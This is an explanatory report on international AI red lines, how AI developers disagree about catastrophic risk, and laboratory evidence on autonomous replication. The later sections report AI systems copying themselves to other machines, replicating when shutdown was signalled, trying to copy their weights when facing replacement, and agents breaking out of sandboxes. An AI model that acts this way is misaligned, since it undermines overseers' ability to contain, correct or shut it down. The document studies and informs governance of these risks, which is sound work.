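# Disagreement among AI developers about catastrophic risk, and what red lines do about it

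## What are AI red lines, and why might developers' fear of catastrophe make them unnecessary?

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specified behavior or use of AI, meant to apply whatever the system's developer thinks of the risk. Campaigners want governments to agree internationally on such prohibitions for a few dangers they consider intolerable anywhere. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they want to avoid catastrophe too, and they have written internal rules for doing so. If developers already fear catastrophe, a rule against causing it may be unnecessary. One reply is that developers can share this fear and still disagree about what would cause a catastrophe and how soon it would happen.

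Red lines can restrict what people do with AI or what an AI system itself will do. A ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI binds governments and their officers, even if the software could make those decisions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the policy site OECD.AI, gives an example of the second kind, in which developers would have to build systems that refuse to help make biological weapons, no matter how a user phrases the request. The article compares these red lines to the safeguards against a reactor meltdown. Because a fine cannot undo irreversible harm, the operator has to show in advance that the failure will not happen.

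### Replication and weapons

This report uses two dangers as examples throughout. One is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval. The other is help with weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Researchers call such help "uplift", meaning how much more capable an AI system makes someone at a harmful task than they would be without it.

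Both dangers appear in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those present included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The scientists worked on the text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second.

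IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems at least as capable as the original. The statement also rules out any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The other three lines concern power-seeking, damaging cyberattacks and deception. The line on deception protects the other four by forbidding systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one.

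The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will stay within the lines. They suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. According to the OECD.AI article, developers of today's large language models probably cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can trace well enough why such a model produces what it does.

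The red line on replication looks easier to define than the one on weapons, and the OECD.AI article treats it that way because copying involves identifiable actions. The weapons line depends on the word "substantially", so somebody has to decide how much help is too much. But the Beijing wording on replication also covers self-improvement, which is harder to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Participants pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any chosen limit contentious.

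### The request for an agreement by the end of 2026

The Beijing statement was a proposal from scientists. The campaign to turn such proposals into international law began on September 22, 2025, when two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

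The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but they do not say which lines. The organizers offer examples, including self-replication and weapons of mass destruction, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their example on weapons would forbid deploying a system that "facilitates" the development of such weapons. Read literally, that test is stricter than the Beijing statement's, because a model that gives a little help could fail it and still pass the Beijing test.

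Governments are going to miss the deadline. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, but GDN Online reported that the UN did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, signed a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). The leaders of the United States and China did not sign it. The appeal asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

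The clearest sign came on November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. With just over five weeks left in 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, transparency, independent oversight and support for poorer countries, but no prohibitions. The campaign's organizers had also set a more modest goal for the end of 2026, which was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to open them. Either would only have started the talks.

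### The limits that companies set for themselves

Without an agreement, developers have written many of the limits now in force on frontier AI. These limits are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A company sets out its thresholds, and what it will do when it reaches them, in its safety framework. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

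These documents are backed by voluntary international commitments that 20 technology organizations signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The commitments included setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In practice, a company tests a model for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards or stops if the model has reached its threshold. For example, if a model exceeds a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

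A threshold of this kind can look much like a red line, but the company picks it, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the policy afterwards. A red line would bind the company from outside. The organizers of the Global Call treat the frameworks as a starting point, to be harmonized across companies and strengthened. Participants in the London meeting suggested that regulators could begin by checking whether companies follow their own policies. That would help with a company that breaks its commitments, but not with one that sets its threshold very high, or sets none, because it thinks the danger is remote.

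### The redundancy argument

The case against bothering with red lines runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe would harm AI developers along with everyone else.
2. Developers know this.
3. People do not knowingly bring a catastrophe on themselves.
4. So developers will stay short of the line without being told to, and a red line adds nothing.

The argument that developers' fear of catastrophe makes red lines unnecessary has some merit. Nobody needs a law to keep pilots from deliberately crashing their own planes, and executives have families, fortunes and reputations that a disaster would destroy. A badly written prohibition could also block harmless work and make regulators spend time supervising people who would have acted safely anyway.

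The White House has shown a version of this confidence. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing" by executives who "understand that they have to self-police". The accord relies for now on the companies' own sense of what is dangerous, but it does not go as far as the redundancy argument, because its text allows that the steps might one day become law.

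The trouble lies between the second premise and the third. Developers may know that a catastrophe would be terrible for them. It does not follow that they know which action would cause one. A pilot can see the mountain. A developer deciding whether to release a model has test results, arguments and a guess. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs a further premise, which it leaves unstated: that developers agree on where the danger lies. If two of them put it in different places, at least one is wrong, and a developer that puts it too far off will walk past the real edge while sincerely trying to avoid it. (Agreement would not be enough if they were all wrong together, but without it the argument fails straight away.)

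Suppose a developer expects to gain G by releasing a model, would lose L in a catastrophe, and thinks the release has probability p of causing one. If it simply weighs the expected loss against the gain, it holds back when p × L is greater than G. If L is 10,000 times G, the developer should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A company that puts the chance at 1 in 100 therefore stops, while one that puts it at 1 in a million goes ahead, even though both would lose the same amount and dread it equally. Making the catastrophe worse would not guarantee that every developer holds back, because for any finite L there is some p low enough to make release look sensible.

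The first two premises concern L, but the disagreement is about p. The case for red lines can confuse the two as well. The organizers of the Global Call report that the same six areas of risk, including weapons uplift and loss of control, came up in every workshop they held, and they see in this a potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable. They may be right, but people can agree on which outcomes are unacceptable without agreeing on whether any of them is close. The signatories of the White House accord are an example. They come from companies whose leaders are split between slowing AI development down and pressing ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

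### Three ways in which restraint fails

A *belief gap* is a failure of restraint that arises because developers disagree about the danger. Suppose two companies run the same test, and in both cases the model copies itself to a second server. One company takes this as a warning and halts. The other notes that the server had no real defenses, concludes that escape in the real world is a long way off, and releases its model. The second company is a skeptical developer, which also wants to avoid catastrophe but thinks this particular danger is remote, small or already manageable.

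The redundancy argument also has weak points unrelated to disagreement. One is an *incentive gap*, which arises when a developer gains by going ahead even though it believes the danger is real. For example, a company might accept that its model could help someone plan an attack with a biological weapon. The company would collect all of the revenue from releasing the model, while most of the victims would be strangers. If it would bear only a hundredth of the loss in the example above, it will tolerate a risk of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The first premise fails here because a catastrophe need not harm the developer in proportion to the damage.

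An *assurance gap* arises when a developer would hold back if others did, but cannot be sure they will. For example, two companies might each be willing to wait six months before letting a model improve itself, but neither can see into the other's data centers. Each reasons that if its rival goes ahead, the world will face the danger anyway and its own waiting will have achieved very little, so neither waits.

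Campaigners mostly cite the incentive and assurance gaps to explain why red lines must be international. The OECD.AI article warns of a "race to the bottom" in which competition rewards speed over safety, and the organizers of the Global Call use the same phrase about companies moving to countries with laxer laws. Disagreement about the danger is a separate problem. If a company had no rivals and had to pay for every harm it caused, it would have no reason to run a risk it believed in, but it would still go ahead if it saw no risk.

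## How far apart are AI developers on the danger, and does argument bring them closer?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued in public about whether to slow down. Four of them backed a coordinated slowdown, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected it. It would be easy to read this as a split between people who fear AI and people who don't. But the question "is AI dangerous?" combines four questions, and a developer can answer each of them differently:

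1. Is the danger possible?
2. Is it near?
3. How bad would it be?
4. Does it need a common rule, or can each company deal with it alone?

A belief gap comes from disagreement over the first three. The fourth is partly a question about institutions, so two developers could agree entirely about the danger and still disagree about whether companies need a shared rule to avoid it.

### The call for a slowdown

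On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He does not want a complete halt. The Chinese news report *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (凤凰网, 2026) describes his warning that if the industry does not restrain itself, AI will soon advance faster than ordinary people can understand and will eventually escape human control. His plan would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies. It also calls for government regulation and for coordination between countries, including authoritarian ones (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, ABC News, 2026).

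Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, replied within hours that "Dario is right", according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the call (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman added that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be, and that competition did not excuse recklessness.

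These four companies therefore agree that the danger is close enough to justify slowing down now. But they have not agreed on a red line, and a company that slows down can still pass any given limit later.

### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

Zuckerberg replied on September 15 that companies have a strong incentive to make their models do what users ask, because people won't want to use agents that are "misaligned with them" (post quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also argued that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He gave Muse as an example of restraint. Meta held back this AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure. He pointed out that Meta did this without asking its rivals to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*,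 2026).

This mainly answers the fourth question. Zuckerberg did not say that AI could never escape human control. He advised companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that automatically improves itself, which suggests he sees some danger in the race. But later in the month he complained to NBC News about rhetoric "filled with doom", and he expects "a very positive future for everyone". He is probably less worried than Amodei, but he could make the same argument even if he were equally worried.

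How well the argument works depends on the danger. An agent that copies itself to other computers without permission is not doing what its user asked. Customers who found out would object, and the company would have a commercial reason to fix the problem if somebody noticed it in time. In the case of uplift, by contrast, a person trying to make a biological weapon wants an agent that does exactly what it is asked, and the victims are not the company's customers. Liability would give the company some reason to protect them, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned.

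The Muse delay shows that a company can hold back a product when it sees a problem. Zuckerberg told NBC that each lab should take the time it needs "when it sees that there are issues". That advice does not help when developers disagree about the danger, because a company that sees no issues will not take extra time.

### LeCun's and Huang's doubts about the danger itself

Yann LeCun disagrees with Amodei at a more basic level. He does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", which are meant to learn how their surroundings work and predict what happens next.

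One of those incidents was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun blamed the people who built the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He thinks the sandboxes leaked, the agents did what they had been told to do, and competent security would have prevented the attack. He doesn't dispute that the attack happened, only that it is evidence of AI systems becoming hard to control.

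At an event in Seoul on October 12, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, because progress is gradual, no superhuman system will suddenly appear. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The source, in Korean, is 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Two other remarks LeCun made in Seoul are less reassuring than he intended. He said that AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters a lot for autonomous replication, because breaking into a computer and setting up a working copy of the AI there are mostly software tasks. He also said that AI development would be safer than building jets if it had proper safety standards. But jet makers do not set their own standards, and a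 regulator has to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Although LeCun was arguing against a slowdown, his comparison is compatible with a common rule for AI developers.

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips that many AI companies use. He does not develop frontier models or decide when they are safe to release, but he influences people who do. In September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina (2026), *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He called predictions of extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). This is an extreme answer to the second question, but it leaves the first one open, because 2030 is only about three years away.

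Huang's advice to companies resembles Zuckerberg's. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Huang thinks companies should pause if they notice a product isn't safe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He sees no need for new laws.

### Chinese developers

Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes both chips and AI models, gave a different reason for not slowing down. In remarks reported by 凤凰网 on October 8, he said that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less than people in the American industry do. He said Chinese companies should first catch up, and that they will sense the dangers of the most advanced AI only once they reach a high enough level. He expects them to then judge the matter as the leading American companies do.

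Xu did not call the danger imaginary. He expects developers to agree about it eventually, through experience rather than argument. If he is right, the disagreement between American and Chinese developers is temporary. But each company would learn to recognize the danger by getting close to it, so the companies behind would keep speeding up while those ahead tried to slow down.

Chinese AI experts also rejected the slowdown in December, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation (Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). But Chinese developers differ on common rules, and at least one, Z.ai, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

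### The positions side by side

The table shows each leader's answers to the four questions, based on the statements above. A dash means the answer is unclear from those statements.

| Company and speaker | Is the danger possible? | Is it near? | How bad would it be? | Does it need a common rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | Yes, people could lose control of AI | Yes, unless the industry slows down | A threat to humanity at worst | Yes, a coordinated slowdown, regulation and outside evaluators |
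| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | Yes | Near enough to slow down now | Bad enough to outweigh competitive pressure | Yes, national requirements and compatible international approaches |
| Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) | Yes, judging by his support for Amodei | Near enough to slow down now | – | Yes, supports coordination |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk) | Yes, judging by his support for Amodei | Near enough to slow down now | – | Yes, supports coordination |
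| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | Accepts that agents can be misaligned | – | Expects a very good future and dislikes talk of doom | No, each company should act on the problems it sees |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | No, takeover is science fiction | No, progress is gradual | Recent incidents were preventable | Opposes a slowdown but favors safety standards |
| Huawei (Xu Zhijun) | Yes, and advanced developers will notice it | Not yet felt in China | – | Catch up first, then balance development and risk |
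| Nvidia (Jensen Huang), a supplier and not a frontier developer | No chance of AI ending the world by 2030 | No | – | No new laws and no industry-wide slowdown |

Only LeCun and Huang clearly reject the danger Amodei describes, and neither runs a company that competes with Anthropic or OpenAI to build the most capable language models. Among the companies that do, the open disagreement is mostly about the fourth question, so the gap in beliefs looks smaller than the angriest quotations suggest. But the table covers general attitudes to AI, and a company could support a slowdown while dismissing a particular danger, or oppose one while taking great care over biological weapons. In these statements, the speakers hardly ever mention autonomous replication or uplift, and none of them says what test result would make them stop.

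### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

What executives say in public may not match what they think, because they are addressing investors, regulators, customers and staff at once. Huang has suggested that AI leaders who warn of doom have other motives (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*), and critics can say the same of him because he sells AI chips.

Statements can also change faster than beliefs are likely to. Dina contrasts Huang's figure of zero with his advice in August, a few weeks earlier, that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks don't strictly contradict, since someone who sees no danger can still tell a frightened company to slow down. But someone who had heard only the August advice would have thought Huang's view was much closer to Amodei's.

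Chinese statements on the slowdown are especially hard to interpret. Amodei had also called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, and the Chinese foreign ministry objected within days (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). A Chinese executive could share all of Amodei's fears and still reject his proposals because they include curbs on China.

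A chief executive does not speak for everyone at the company. Constantin reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that staff at AI labs believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His statement is much blunter than any in the table.

### What surveys of experts add

Surveys avoid some of these problems because people answer anonymously and give numbers. But they reach very few of the people who make the decisions.

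The largest recent survey on specific dangers is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their area of expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

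On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 21.0% chance that deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks would. The first category includes weapons development and "self-proliferation", which is close to autonomous replication. The experts estimated that practical, affordable safety measures would reduce both figures to about 12%.

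These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Most participants' expected harm was around the middle level, but Saeri and colleagues report that they "diverge sharply" on how likely a catastrophe is. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, and they still disagreed after three rounds of seeing each other's reasons. The researchers conclude that the method exposes such disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

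The averages are probably also too high to represent developers' views. The panel consisted of people who work on AI risk, and people who think a subject is unimportant seldom specialize in it. Only nine participants, or 4%, worked at frontier AI companies. The definition of catastrophe also affects the estimates. Forecasting tournaments that set a higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same deadline.

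Field (2025) surveyed a wider range of AI researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off. Others saw future AI as an agent that may try to preserve itself and resist control.

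Field's results suggest that people in AI commonly think catastrophic risks deserve concern but are overstated. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The industry respondents, fewer than 20 people, averaged above the midpoint on both.

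### What the two sides disagree about

Argument is more likely to settle a disagreement about facts than one about values. To find out which kind divides people on existential risk from AI, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers and executives have been guests. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that conflicted.

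In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts, and 11% over values. The share for current facts was only half of what one would expect from how often the guests mentioned them.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. LeCun thinks countermeasures always emerge, as they did with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that after an existential failure, nobody would be left to develop them.

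This supports the reply to the redundancy argument. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, the researchers remarked that the divisions persist even though both sides want to avoid catastrophe. The evidence is limited, though, because podcast guests are not a fair sample of developers and, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, what people say on air may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinion. Language models also did most of the classification, and human reviewers checked only a sample.

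The disagreement is over predictions and mechanisms, which evidence can in principle settle. But a forecast about 2050 may stay unsettled until then, and a causal claim about superintelligence is hard to test before anyone has built one.

### Whether argument changes minds

Several studies have tested whether argument brings developers closer. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random, and compared their opinions before and after reading it. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance.

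*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of argument than a few minutes of reading. In a tournament, specialists debated "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic about AI, and after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

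The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the tournament, then ran a more intensive study called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilization. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

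For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a paper on the project appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
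|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by a fifth, and the skeptics' hardly moved. At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

In the previous section's example, a developer should hold back if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk up to 2100 were spread evenly over 100 major releases. The concerned group's estimate would then be about 1 in 500 for each release, and the skeptics' about 1 in 83,000. A developer that accepted the concerned group's estimate would stop and one that accepted the skeptics' would go ahead, even though the two groups had discussed the risk carefully for eight weeks.

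Field suggests that skeptics may not have understood the case for concern, because the respondents who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. The adversarial collaboration also counts against Field's explanation, since its skeptics spent more hours on it than their opponents did and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

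### What divided the forecasters

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, a broader category that includes large falls in population or well-being. The skeptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Of the four questions, they nearly agreed on whether the danger is possible but disagreed on whether it is near. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

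The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans spread across the continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas to a skeptic each extra step is another place where the argument could go wrong. Koçak and colleagues found a slight difference of the same kind on the podcast, where pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

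The institute asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. Many popular topics were poor cruxes, including AI's near-term effects on the economy. The two groups also tended to choose different cruxes, so evidence that would reassure one group would often not change the other's view. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

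Autonomous replication was one of the strongest cruxes. The question was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted theory but said a real demonstration would raise their risk estimates. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

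Even so, the institute calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. It explains that a much better crux may not exist, because two people who knew of a single question likely to bring them together would probably disagree less already. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that a developer's view of the danger may depend partly on the views of its peers.

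The project is a limited guide to AI companies. It was small, the organizers chose participants because they disagreed, and most of the skeptics were professional-standard forecasters with no AI product to sell. The discussions also took place in 2023, when models were far weaker. And opponents who work together can converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, found that about 34% of participants reported a shift in somebody's beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

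Still, these conditions favored agreement, since there was plenty of time and no product launch at stake. Most executives will never spend 80 hours on the other side's case. A demonstration seems more likely than further debate to persuade a skeptical developer. But a convincing demonstration of autonomous replication would require an AI system that can already do most of what the red line is supposed to prevent.

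## Is autonomous replication close, and would it be dangerous?

In laboratory tests, AI systems can already copy themselves from one computer to another if the computers are badly defended. Nobody has yet shown that the copies could survive outside the laboratory while people were trying to remove them, so developers who accept the same test results can still disagree about how close autonomous replication is. Most of the tests don't address whether it would cause a catastrophe.

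### The parts of replication

To replicate without human help, an AI system has to do four things:

- It has to get computing power, either by earning money and buying it or by breaking into other people's machines.
- It has to copy its weights, the billions of numbers that store what a model has learned, along with the software that runs them.
- It has to start the copy and keep it running despite faults, bills and security updates.
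- It has to resist shutdown once somebody notices it.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar list. AISI tests whether frontier models can complete tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

How hard each part of autonomous replication is depends on the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, including an AI system with internet access. Companies keep the weights of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, on their own servers, so a closed model would have to steal its weights before it could run a copy elsewhere.

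Success at the separate parts can make replication look closer than it is. If a system has a 70% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the parts are independent, it will complete all four in a row only about 24% of the time. But if nobody stops it from making ten independent attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. From the same numbers, one developer could conclude that the system usually fails and another that it will eventually succeed.

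A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to. AISI found no evidence up to late 2025 of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but some experiments have come close. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

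### Opposite conclusions in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 Pan, Dai and two other computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They had tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave each model software for running commands on a computer, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene. Qwen produced a separate, working copy in nine of ten trials, and Llama did so in five.

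Pan and colleagues contrasted this with the ratings from OpenAI and Google, which had reported the lowest level of replication risk for models that were more capable overall. The Fudan team said it had mostly followed the companies' methods but had improved the software around the model, so that the system planned three steps ahead and described what was still missing. A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate.

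The UK institute published its own set of tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. These covered a much longer series of steps, from getting money and computing power to keeping a copy running on a new machine. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed ten attempts at each task, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the institute scored the tasks separately and never asked a model to do them all in sequence.

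On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Even so, AISI concluded that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

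These results don't contradict each other, because many of the difficulties were already solved when the Fudan experiment began. The model already had a suitable computer, and its weights and software were in the folder where it started work. No defender was looking for the copy. Pan and colleagues counted a replication as successful if the copy was alive, separate and able to do what the original did, and by that definition their claim was right. AISI was asking whether a model could spread across the internet without anyone noticing.

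The Fudan team also tested shutdown by adding code that detected a shutdown signal and told the system to replicate before it stopped, which it did. This shows that a person could build a system that is hard to turn off, but not that the model would have resisted shutdown without that instruction. In one failed trial, the system ended its own run by mistake when it shut down the program it relied on for reasoning.

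Reasonable readers can disagree about whether this crossed the Beijing scientists' red line. The scientists wanted no system to be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and in the Fudan trials a human had told the system to do it. But if the human contributes only one sentence, the system can probably do the rest without approval.

### Replication tests in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research published a test that combined several parts of autonomous replication. They told a model to break into another computer, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

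| Model | Release | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 33% | 27% |

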